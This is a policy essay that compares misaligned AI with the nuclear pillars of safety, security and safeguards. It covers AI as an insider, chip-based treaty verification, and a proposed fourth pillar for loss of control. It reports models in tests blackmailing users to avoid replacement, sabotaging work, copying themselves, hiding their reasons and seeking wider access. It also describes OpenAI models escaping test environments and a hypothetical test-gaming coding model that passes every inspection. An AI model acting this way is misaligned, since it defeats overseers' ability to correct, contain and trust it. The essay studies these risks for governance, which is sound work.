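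- **Covertness** is how well the insider hides. An AI system might be harder to catch than a person because it works faster, is less familiar to investigators and may have learned from every published insider case.
- **Timing** is whether the tendency to do harm develops before or after the insider joins the organisation.
- **Access** is how much the insider can reach legitimately, and therefore how much damage it can do without obtaining more.

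A misaligned model would differ from the typical human insider on these variables. Martin and Mercer think human insiders are most dangerous when a capable outsider recruits and directs them. A misaligned model may have no such handler, and so no secret meetings or payments for investigators to discover. Most known human insiders also turn against their employer after joining, whereas a model may already have an unintended goal from its training when it is deployed. This makes checks before deployment more important for AI than checks before hiring are for most employees. Martin and Mercer point out, however, that new data, tampering or a series of well-meant changes to its instructions could also alter a model's behaviour later.

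Employees often accumulate permissions as they change jobs, because nobody cancels the old ones. Martin and Mercer expect AI systems to start with access to more information than a typical employee, since organisations use them to process large volumes of data. An agent might also persuade a manager that it needs more permissions to finish a task. The manager would have to judge the request, perhaps without understanding the task as well as the agent does.

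Martin and Mercer divide protection into measures before an organisation grants trust, measures afterwards, and foundations such as governance and culture. They admit that none of the usual checks on a job applicant transfers directly to a model. The document that a developer publishes about a model's purpose and test results might serve as a kind of CV, and a public body could keep something like a criminal record of the model's past misconduct. Organisations could learn something about the model's background from where the developer built it and with what data. After deployment, they could monitor it for unusual activity, much as they do with staff.

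Their article sets out a framework for research and does not test whether these methods work on AI. Martin and Mercer describe the evidence on insider risk as weak for both people and AI systems, and say there is limited evidence that many established personnel-security practices work. A company that copied such a practice could therefore have a well-organised procedure without much assurance that it prevents harm. AI may be easier to test than people, because a company can cheaply put a model through thousands of simulated temptations, which it cannot do with a job applicant. However, some models can distinguish a test from real use, which is also a problem for safety cases.

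### A gap in American insider programmes

Changing "person" to "entity" would have practical consequences in the United States, where government agencies and their contractors run formal insider programmes. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that these programmes may not cover AI models. Most of the rules behind the programmes refer to "a person" or "personnel", because people were the only possible insiders when the rules were written.

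The memorandum reduces insider risk to two elements: authorised access to something valuable, and actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not. On access, Pistillo and colleagues point out that the US Department of War has put AI models on classified networks. Its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff build there may work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

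As evidence of harmful actions, Pistillo and colleagues cite tests in which models tried to report information without permission, blackmail people, sabotage work or copy themselves elsewhere. Other models secretly sought wider access or lied about what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in a contrived test does not show that a model will act the same way in ordinary use. The tests are better evidence of what models can do than of how often a deployed agent would do it.

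The US task force's definition of insider risk has an advantage over the IAEA's idea of an insider adversary, who acts with awareness, intent and motivation. The US definition includes harm that someone does "wittingly or unwittingly", so an agency could deal with an AI model that leaks a secret without having to decide whether the leak was intentional. The definition also covers people who believe they are doing the right thing. Bunn mentions Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the computers of the Ignalina nuclear plant to draw attention to the need for better security.

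Pistillo and colleagues recommend that agencies test each model under conditions that resemble its actual job, monitor it continuously in use, and add controls that prevent harm even if the model evades both the tests and the monitoring. They also want a written list of behaviours that would disqualify a model from access, with procedures for containing it and withdrawing its permissions. Agencies would then treat AI more like employees, whose clearance they can review at any time.

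The memorandum suggests that the risk from AI may even exceed the risk from staff, because programmes to manage human insiders already exist. That conclusion is less certain than the gap it shows in the insider rules. A model outside an insider programme may still be subject to general computer security rules, which restrict what software can do on a classified network, and the memorandum does not establish how much protection those rules provide.

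### How far the comparison holds

Pistillo and colleagues also claim that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is a fair description of the possible harm, since a leaked document does the same damage whether an employee or an AI agent sent it. But it is a much less accurate guide to defence, because many measures against insiders depend on facts about people that are not true of AI.

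One such fact is that employees are separate individuals. The IAEA's two-person rule requires two qualified people to keep each other and the nuclear material in view, so that one can report the other. The IAEA also advises managers to rotate the pairs, because friends may become complacent. If a company uses two copies of the same model, one to write code and the other to review it, rotating them achieves nothing, because they share the same weaknesses. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure. If a reviewer misses one harmful change in 100, two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would both miss about one in 10,000, but two copies that make identical mistakes would still miss one in 100.

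Human conspiracies create a similar weakness, and nuclear security has not dealt with them very well. Bunn notes that the two-person rule gives no protection if both people are involved. Many countries, including the United States, design their systems mainly to stop a single insider and leave conspiracies out of the design basis threat, the official description of the adversaries a facility must be able to defeat. Yet one study of major thefts outside the nuclear industry found that cases with several insiders were somewhat more common than cases with one. A company that planned for one misaligned agent could be making the same mistake on a larger scale, since it might be running a thousand copies, which would not need to communicate to act alike.

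Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check one another, as colleagues do. This should help as long as the models make different mistakes, though models trained on similar data may share some. A human reviewer would be more independent but might struggle to keep up. Using copies of one model does have an advantage for the defender, because a fault in one copy is a good reason to suspect them all, whereas catching one dishonest technician reveals little about the others. The company can also withdraw the model everywhere.

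AI agents also have no career to lose. The IAEA advises employers to make clear that they will punish deliberate violations, because the prospect of dismissal or prosecution may deter insiders. Martin and Mercer propose deterring the outsiders who might plant or manipulate a model, rather than the model itself, but this would do nothing about a goal that came from training. Threatening the model could make matters worse. They describe a test in which a model could either blackmail its user or accept replacement, and it chose blackmail. The test was artificial, but it suggests that the prospect of replacement would not reliably restrain a model in the way that dismissal might restrain an employee.

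Security planners have encountered people whom punishment does not deter. In 2004, thieves in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two bank managers and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. The bank required two managers to open the vault, so the thieves coerced both. Bunn concludes that employers need controls on theft even when they trust all their staff. The same reasoning applies to AI, except that a company has no good reason to expect fear of punishment to restrain any of its AI agents.

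Human insiders also tend to give warnings. Bunn cites research on computer-related cases in which 97% of the perpetrators had already worried supervisors or colleagues, but their organisations had ignored the signs. Investigators know much less about what the early signs would be in an AI agent. But a company can record everything an agent does. De Laet reminds Belgian operators that monitoring must respect employees' privacy, and no comparable rule protects an agent. A company could therefore monitor AI agents much more thoroughly than staff, provided that a person or another system can interpret the records.

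Martin and Mercer doubt that current language models have intentions in the human sense. They discuss an experiment in which a model that had been told management disapproved of insider trading used confidential information about a company to trade shares, then hid the reason from its manager. They think this may not have been deliberate deceit, because the disapproval may simply have had no bearing on how the model pursued its stated goal of making money. They argue that misleading answers do not amount to scheming, because the models lack human consciousness or self-awareness. Yet they accept that a model might deceive in ways that nobody instructed or foresaw.

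For a security planner, whether the model is conscious matters less than what it does after the company blocks its first attempt. If the trading model hid its reasons because its instructions were ambiguous, clearer instructions might solve the problem. If it hid them to keep making money, it might respond to closer supervision by finding a better excuse. The original trade looks the same in both cases, but the first calls for better design and the second for precautions against an adversary. Pistillo and colleagues can leave intent out of their definition of insider risk, but a company still needs some idea of the model's intent to choose a remedy.

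Insider protection also depends on an employer that wants to find the insider. Bunn describes how Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist believed to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, emailed a member of staff about his own increasingly dangerous paranoia, and the recipient did not report it. An AI developer would also have a commercial reason to overlook a warning, because acting on it could mean withdrawing its main product from every customer. If the national regulator also preferred not to look, the security pillar would give no foreign inspector the right to check.

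## The view that misaligned AI is a matter for safeguards

A government may prefer not to know that its leading AI company has built a misaligned system, leaving other countries to share the risk with no way of finding out. Nuclear safeguards address a similar problem by letting outsiders check a government's claims. People who want a treaty on advanced AI often hope to verify it by monitoring computer chips much as safeguards monitor uranium. On this view, countries should have to account to one another for the AI systems they run, whatever their own regulators and security staff have concluded.

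### How inspectors notice missing plutonium

A state under full safeguards first declares what nuclear material it has, where it is and in what form. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, then check that the material is there. A 2024 IAEA brochure likens this to auditing a bank. Inspectors count and weigh items, measure their radiation and send small samples to a laboratory.

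The accounts work by subtraction. Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30. It should have 90. If inspectors find only 82, the state has to explain what happened to the other eight.

A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer exclude the possibility of a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. That takes about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90% enrichment, or 125 kilograms at 20%, the lowest level that counts as highly enriched.

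Inspectors try to detect the diversion of a significant quantity in time for other governments to react. The IAEA therefore estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into weapon parts, assuming that the state has already built the workshops and tested the rest of the weapon. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reported the detection goals below. The IAEA may relax these goals for a state that it has concluded has no undeclared activity.

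| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make weapon parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

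Cochran criticised these figures, pointing out that a state could finish its weapon parts well within the one month that the goal allows for detecting missing metal. Measurement errors can also hide a theft. A plant that processes 80 tonnes of used fuel a year handles roughly 800 kilograms of plutonium, and its accounts may be out by 0.5% to 1%, or four to eight kilograms. Cochran concluded that a state could take a significant quantity from such a plant over a year without detection, and from a plant ten times larger in about a month.

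The IAEA's threshold depends partly on its budget. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses a threshold of four kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would need to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that Moore considers chronically too small.

### Material that nobody declared

The undeclared activities discovered in the 1990s included work on a nuclear weapon in Iraq, which had hidden part of that work inside its declared programme. In March 1995, the Board of Governors reiterated that safeguards should verify the "correctness and completeness" of states' declarations (IAEA, 2013). A declaration is correct if everything it lists is there, and complete if it leaves nothing out.

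Completeness is harder to check because inspectors have to look in places nobody has told them about. They compare the state's account with satellite images and published research. They also wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles of highly enriched uranium can reveal work the state never mentioned.

The IAEA words its conclusions to match what it was able to look for. If a state has accepted wider access under the 1997 protocol, the agency can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For other states under full safeguards, it concludes only that the declared material stayed in peaceful use. It bases both conclusions on finding no indication to the contrary.

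### Chips in the place of uranium

The strongest argument for extending safeguards to AI is that they could reduce distrust between governments. Suppose two rival countries are developing advanced AI, and each says that its systems are aligned and that it would stop if they were not. Neither can check, so each may suspect the other of cutting corners and hurry to keep up. The IAEA likewise says that distrust could itself lead a state to consider acquiring nuclear weapons, and that an "objective international auditor" helps to dispel it. AI already has a comparable problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well.

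Auditors need something to count, and in 2024 Sastry and colleagues proposed computing hardware, which is tangible and comes from a concentrated supply chain, unlike data and algorithms. In 2023, Baker studied the successes and failures of nuclear arms control and argued that verifying AI might be manageable if verification focused on chips and governments developed the methods and institutions early. Hatz summarises both arguments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that chips, like nuclear material, require large investments and have both civilian and military uses.

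Later proposals apply the nuclear methods in more detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on the IAEA's idea of correctness and completeness for its framework. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a declaration is complete if it accounts for every chip that could train a model, and correct if the chips are doing what the declaration says. To test completeness, inspectors would monitor electricity use across the national grid and look for consumption that the declared data centres and other users do not explain. The proposal does not cover data centres that generate their own power.

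*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes that inspectors test correctness by capturing all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre and storing a time-stamped hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes checks on chips to enforce a ban on large-scale training. One option is to limit the speed of the connections between chips, so that they could run existing AI services but not train large new models.

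An AI system running outside the declared inventory would resemble undeclared nuclear material. Suppose a misaligned agent copies itself to a data centre that its developer does not control, and inspectors notice a workload that nobody can explain. They could report it without knowing whether a company, a thief or the agent itself had started it. According to *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022), a failure to declare nuclear material shifts the burden of proof to the state, which must satisfy the agency that the failure has nothing to do with diversion. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to keep track of the systems on their territory, and inspectors could apply it without knowing a system's goals.

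### Copies, smuggled chips and small changes

The subtraction in nuclear accounts works because the same plutonium cannot be in two places. If someone steals eight kilograms, the store holds eight kilograms less. But an AI model consists of weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and a thief can copy the file without changing the original, so an inspector's count would not reveal the theft. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues acknowledged this limit and noted that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

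Copying also makes timely detection much harder. Inspectors have a chance to catch a diversion while the state is turning plutonium into weapon parts, which takes days at least. A copied model is ready to use as soon as someone loads it onto suitable chips. An inspectorate that met a one-month detection goal could still find the copy only after it had been running for weeks.

Chips are easier to count than copies, but they give off no radiation that border detectors could pick up. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice dismantled it.

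The smallest number of chips worth monitoring may also fall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, and that developers can combine several small sites for one large training run. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor data centres with only a few hundred chips. Small plants are similarly difficult for nuclear inspectors. Cochran quotes an estimate that a centrifuge plant could make 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium a year using less than 100 kilowatts. But running a finished model can take much less equipment than training it, and Gomes notes that people already run compressed versions of published models on consumer hardware.

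Even a perfect count of chips would not measure misalignment. A significant quantity is meaningful because a bomb needs a certain amount of plutonium. Computing power affects how capable a model is, and so how much harm it could do, but there is no amount at which a model acquires an unintended goal. Changing a model's behaviour may also take very little computing. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which ten specially designed training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. The experiment shows that a model can change in an important way without an increase in chips or electricity that an inspector would notice. It is not evidence of how unintended goals arise, because the researchers made the change deliberately.

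### A government that is honestly wrong

Safeguards work best against a state that knows what it is hiding. The IAEA's examples of concealment include falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies and material that a state borrows from another plant for an inspection. In each case, someone working for the state knows the truth. A government with a misaligned model may not be hiding anything, because its experts tested the model, believed the results and declared it safe.

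States also make honest mistakes about nuclear material. Carlson discusses the cases of South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005–2008, which had failed to declare material or activities to the IAEA. The causes included misunderstandings, insufficient training and weak regulatory oversight. The Board considered the breaches very serious but did not find either country in non-compliance. Inspectors can correct this kind of mistake because they can measure undeclared uranium whether the state lied about it or was confused.

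The inspectors may have no better way to test for a misaligned model than the government had. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that the IAEA's strength comes from physical measurement. Its inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people they inspect. Tests of an AI system can show that it has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

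Unintended goals are at least as difficult, because models with different goals may behave the same way throughout an inspection. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states formally that a set of tests can verify a hypothesis about a model's alignment only if no other hypothesis predicts the same distribution of results. A good scale meets the equivalent condition for plutonium because different masses give different readings, apart from measurement error.

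Foreign inspectors could still correct some honest mistakes. They might find that a government had relied on the company's own summary, or that its experts had left out an awkward test. They would be much less useful if the government had done everything current science allows and was still wrong.

The nuclear rule about "purposes unknown" spares inspectors from having to prove that missing plutonium is going into a bomb. It concerns material that has left peaceful activities, whereas a misaligned model may be exactly where the state said it was, so the rule does not readily support making states prove that a model's unknown goals are harmless. Carlson also argues that the Board cannot infer diversion merely from not knowing the purpose; the evidence must make diversion more likely than not. If uncertainty about goals were enough for a breach, every country with an advanced model would probably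 be in breach. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot establish the absence of hidden objectives, and that methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet mature enough to do so on their own.

### An inspection that finds everything in order

Suppose a country declares 40,000 chips in three data centres, along with six AI models, and gives inspectors a hash of each model's weights. One of the models is the coding model that aims only to pass its tests, though nobody knows this yet. An inspector checks the chips' serial numbers, computes each model's hash, compares the traffic records with the declared work, and finds that everything matches.

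The inspector has learned that the declared chips have not gone to a secret project and that nobody has retrained or replaced the declared models. If the traffic records are complete, the data centres have not been doing undeclared work either. If someone later discovered the coding model's fault, the inventory would also show which data centres had to switch the model off.

The coding model has nevertheless passed the inspection. Its unintended goal was already in the weights when the country declared them, so the hash matches, and the model has been doing only declared work. An aligned model of the same design could use the same number of chips and as much electricity, and produce a file of the same size, so these measurements would not distinguish the two.

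The inspector also does not know whether a copy of any model is running elsewhere or whether the country has undeclared chips. A wider search might settle both questions, but even a perfect search would not reveal the coding model's goal. Seth and Sankarapu similarly argue that, in verification schemes for AI agreements, hardware security, site inspections and records of computing mainly cover the infrastructure around a model, and evidence about the model itself has to come from another source. A government that took the clean inspection report as proof of alignment would be mistaken and might relax its other precautions.

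### Confirming that states keep to agreed tests and limits

Supporters of verification can reply that states could agree on the tests an advanced model must pass and the limits under which it may run, and that inspectors could confirm each state had complied without certifying that the model was aligned. A hash would show whether the model a company deployed was the one it had tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* briefly discusses checking that a developer follows its declared safety case. If the coding model's safety case stated that the model had no internet access and that staff reviewed every change it made, inspectors could examine the network and the review records.

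This approach addresses the problem of distrust well. A government that promised precautions and quietly dropped them would run some risk of discovery, so its rivals would have better grounds for accepting the burden of their own. The approach also fits what safeguards have always done, which is to check whether states keep specific undertakings.

Limits on training could reduce the danger from misalignment more directly, by keeping developers from training models that might pursue unintended goals. Inspectors enforcing the limits would have to find hidden chips and revise the limits as algorithms improved, but they would not have to judge any model's goals. The limits would do nothing about misaligned models already in use.

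For the models that states still allowed, the inspectors' assurance could be no better than the tests. If a test could not detect the coding model's goal, inspectors would still correctly report that the company had run the test. Safety engineers and security specialists would have to design better tests, but inspectors might help by obtaining access to models' weights and internal data. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which researchers examined models' internal activity and caught 95–99% of deceptive answers, while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The method required such access, which independent evaluators do not normally have.

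A treaty modelled on safeguards could give inspectors full access to a model's weights. Governments would probably resist, because an inspector with that access could take a copy, whereas one who weighs plutonium leaves it in the store.

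## The view that misaligned AI needs a fourth pillar

Nuclear safety covers risks from equipment and its operators, security covers risks from thieves and insiders, and safeguards cover risks from governments. None of the three covers the risk that the plutonium itself will work against its guards, but an AI company may be guarding a model that does. On the fourth-pillar view, someone's main job should therefore be to treat the model as a suspect.

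The coding model that aims only to pass its tests could get past all three existing pillars with its unintended goal intact, even if everyone did their usual work properly. A safety regulator might license it because its results were good, security staff might see no sign of tampering, and foreign inspectors might find everything in order.

Any of the three existing pillars could be extended to cover misaligned AI, as their defenders can point out. For example, safety engineers can design tests for deception, and security specialists can treat the model as an insider. The case for a fourth pillar is therefore that each existing pillar would cover misaligned AI only as a sideline, with staff, budgets and laws meant for a different threat.

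Some official and company documents already give loss of control its own heading, though not as a fourth pillar in the nuclear sense. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does so, as does OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead counts loss of control among malfunctions.

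### Assessing, containing and halting a model

A fourth department would first have to find out how a model tends to behave. Researchers distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do when it could act in several ways). The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, lists both as sources of risk. The capabilities include evading human oversight, and the propensities include misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, and "colluding" with other AI systems.

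Companies that sign the code must set risk tiers to help decide whether a model is acceptable. They must define the tiers by capabilities and may also include propensities. This difference has a practical reason, which is that writing a working computer virus once shows that a model can do it, but resisting a hundred temptations doesn't show that it will resist the next, especially if it recognised the first hundred as tests.

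The new department would specialise in this harder kind of measurement, which would require time and access. As a rough guide, the code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Under the code, evaluators should also be able, where appropriate, to examine a model's internal activity and test the version with the fewest protections. Permanent staff could compare results across companies and over several years, which a team that a company hires for one launch cannot do.

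The department would also oversee containment. Engineers can calculate in advance the pressures that a reactor's containment building has to withstand. The barriers around an AI model have to hold even if the model searches them for gaps, so the only convincing test is to have a person or another AI system do the same.

Finally, the department would make sure that people could stop the model. The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. By that definition, a developer that cannot stop its model has lost control of it, even if the model is behaving well. A California State Assembly analysis describes amendments to a frontier AI bill that would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model in a critical incident. The bill became law as SB 53, but its list of what developers must publish about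 a new model does not include shutdown.

A fourth department could go further and require a drill to check how long a halt takes, who may order one, and whether the halt still works after the model has altered the software around it. Even if the drill succeeded, stopping the model in its own data centre would not stop a copy already running elsewhere.

### OpenAI's measures in 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the nearest existing practice. OpenAI had tightened its controls after one of its models got out of a test environment in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model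 moves to the next stage.

A longer account in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how OpenAI's protections change from stage to stage. OpenAI believes that, given the current state of research, it cannot rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so during research it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once employees start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Isolation then protects the company less, so it has to rely more on alignment.

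The review between those two stages is therefore very important. Reviewers have to predict how a model will behave with access it has never had, using evidence gathered while it was confined. If the model can tell when it is confined, that evidence may mislead them. The escape tests have a similar weakness, since a misaligned model might find a gap and not report it.

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models took advantage of a mistake in how its environment was set up and got partial access to the internet. OpenAI halted both training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and corrected the mistake. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work went on for about two and a half hours.

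OpenAI has a central system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the most advanced research models stop producing output. Many reactors use the same principle. Electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and if the power fails, the rods drop in and shut the reactor down.

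The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. In September, most of the delay came after a person had started looking at the problem. A fourth department would have to shorten that part of the delay too, by deciding in advance who can order a halt and on what evidence.

Company policies already include commitments to halt deployment or development if capabilities of concern emerge before the company has suitable protections in place, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes. OpenAI's September pause was instead a response to something a model had done. An earlier slowdown, in August, had both kinds of trigger. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked it to the escape of an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the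 company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

Capability thresholds are easier to write down than rules about conduct. A department responsible for a model's tendencies would have to decide how serious an incident must be to justify a halt, and what the developer must show before restarting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the September pause ended, partly answers the second question. It argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving grades. Full safety cases are still an aim, and OpenAI expects it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unprecedented complexity.

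OpenAI's programme covers the work that a fourth pillar would, which suggests that the work is worth doing but is much weaker evidence that it needs a separate pillar. Isolation comes from computer security and safety cases come from safety engineering, and the company runs both in one programme. An internal advisory group reviews some of the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

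OpenAI also largely judges itself. Outside testers examine its most capable models before public release, but employees may already be using them inside the company by then. A pillar in the nuclear sense would have a legal basis and, at least within each country, a regulator that could refuse permission. OpenAI has called for compatible international approaches to preserving human control and deciding when development should slow or stop. It has not shown that these decisions would need an institution separate from those for safety and security.

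### How lawmakers classify the problem

California and the European Union both name loss of control in their rules for advanced AI, but they classify it differently. The preamble to California's law, SB 53 (archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), follows the familiar division between misuse and accidents. It refers to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples.

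The definitions that follow are more specific. A catastrophic risk is one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model, which the law defines by the computing power used to train it, and the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
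- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The third item is close to what a fourth pillar would cover. The second item also covers some misaligned AI, and its wording avoids a dispute about whether software can commit a crime.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The law defines four kinds of incident, and the last column of the table gives the nuclear pillar that each most resembles. The law does not mention these pillars.

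| Incident under SB 53 | Must harm have occurred? | Nearest nuclear pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them | Yes, death or bodily injury | Security |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes | Safety or security, depending on the cause |
| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury | Safety |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk | None fits easily |

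The deception category in the final law is unusual because it requires a report even if nobody has been harmed. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments narrowed some other categories to incidents that actually result in harm. A developer may therefore have to report a model that secretly disables its monitoring, even if staff catch it at once. If a model escapes the developer's control without deceiving anyone, the developer may not have to report it until somebody is hurt.

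The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This keeps routine research out of the reports, but the state may not hear about some of the best evidence of a model's tendencies. California has in effect created a separate category for models that work against their overseers, but the same office receives all four kinds of report.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that loss of control is one of four risks that companies must always assess under the European code. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyber capabilities, and harmful manipulation. The code lists misalignment with human intent or values as a possible source of loss of control, along with deception and power-seeking.

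But the code splits the protective measures between one commitment on safety and another on security, and misaligned AI appears in both. The safety measures include defences against a model that might subvert its other protections. For security, the glossary in *AI Act Documents* defines insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, as well as accidental leaks of a model. The security annex requires companies to protect themselves against insiders, including models that copy themselves out of the company or carry out sabotage.

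Most of the detailed insider measures in that annex are still better suited to human insiders than to models. They include background checks on staff, training to recognise insider threats, and inspection of training data for signs of tampering. Sandboxes, isolated environments for running software, are the one measure aimed directly at preventing a model from escaping.

An exemption in the code also supports the fourth-pillar argument. A company does not have to follow the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could get a better model for free, but it makes less sense for sabotage. A company might give a moderately capable model access to its software, and the model could do damage there even if outsiders can download a better one. The safety commitment would still apply, but the company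 would have no duty under the security commitment to protect itself against the model as an insider.

### How security became a pillar

The nuclear scheme has already had one late addition, physical protection. The IAEA issued its first guidance on the subject in 1975, and an international convention opened for signature in 1980. The convention's rules on protection originally covered nuclear material in international transport. A 2005 amendment extended them to nuclear facilities and to material in use or storage within a country.

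The attacks of 11 September 2001 brought most of the expansion. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Minimization of HEU and plutonium stockpile in civilian use* explains that experts had long worried about transfers of highly enriched uranium between states, and that the attacks turned their attention to terrorists. In 2004 the United States started a programme to return such uranium from civilian sites to the countries that had supplied it and to convert research reactors to low-enriched fuel. President Obama's speech in Prague in 2009 and a series of summits kept pressure on governments. By March 2016, governments had removed or diluted highly enriched uranium and plutonium at 50 facilities in 30 countries.

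Theft of nuclear material was already a known problem when security became a pillar after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Leonid Smirnov repeatedly stole nuclear material in Russia in 1992, and the IAEA's database of trafficking and other incidents goes back to 1993. The attacks mainly changed what governments thought terrorists would be willing to do.

The better justification was that safety and safeguards specialists could all do their jobs well and still leave nuclear material exposed to theft. A research reactor with excellent cooling and perfect records of its fuel might satisfy both safety regulators and safeguards inspectors, even if only a wire fence protected the fuel from thieves. Looking at the reactor from a thief's point of view also led to a different remedy, which was to remove the fuel that made the theft worthwhile.

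Misaligned AI meets the first part of that test, because the coding model could satisfy safety, security and safeguards staff, at least as they work now. It is less clear whether it meets the second part, since most of the proposed remedies come from safety and security. That does not rule out a fourth pillar, because nuclear security also borrowed its guards, locks and background checks from elsewhere. But only the study of a model's tendencies is new, and its methods are immature, so a fourth pillar would depend most on its least reliable work.

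Supporters can also point out that more than 25 years passed between the first guidance and the expansion after 2001, and that it took an attack with no nuclear element to prompt the expansion. If AI followed the same course, states might create the institution only after a disaster. OpenAI's incidents in July and September have given governments some warning, but a company responding to its own incidents falls far short of states agreeing on a new institution.

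Becoming a pillar also strengthened nuclear security's legal powers less than supporters of a fourth pillar might hope. Nilsson (2025), who directed the IAEA's Office of Nuclear Security from 2002 to 2011, still describes nuclear security as a "solely national responsibility" in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework*. At the agency's 2017 General Conference, there were calls to extend security protection to military material, which by one count made up 85% of the world's total. A fourth pillar on the same pattern could have an office in Vienna and published guidance but no power to halt an AI model.

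### Pathogens, which also multiply and change

Dangerous microbes are a difficult comparison for the fourth-pillar view because there is no separate pillar for the microbe's own behaviour. In laboratories, biosafety prevents accidental infections and releases, and biosecurity keeps microbes away from people who would misuse them. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from making weapons out of microbes, but it has no inspectorate like the IAEA's.

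But microbes, unlike plutonium, can multiply and adapt to defences. A few virus particles can start an epidemic, so an inspector cannot rely on weighing the remaining stock. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and viruses mutate to escape immunity from vaccines. If multiplying and adapting were enough to require a new pillar, biologists should have needed one long ago. Instead they adjusted biosafety methods, for example by reassessing the danger when an experiment changes a strain.

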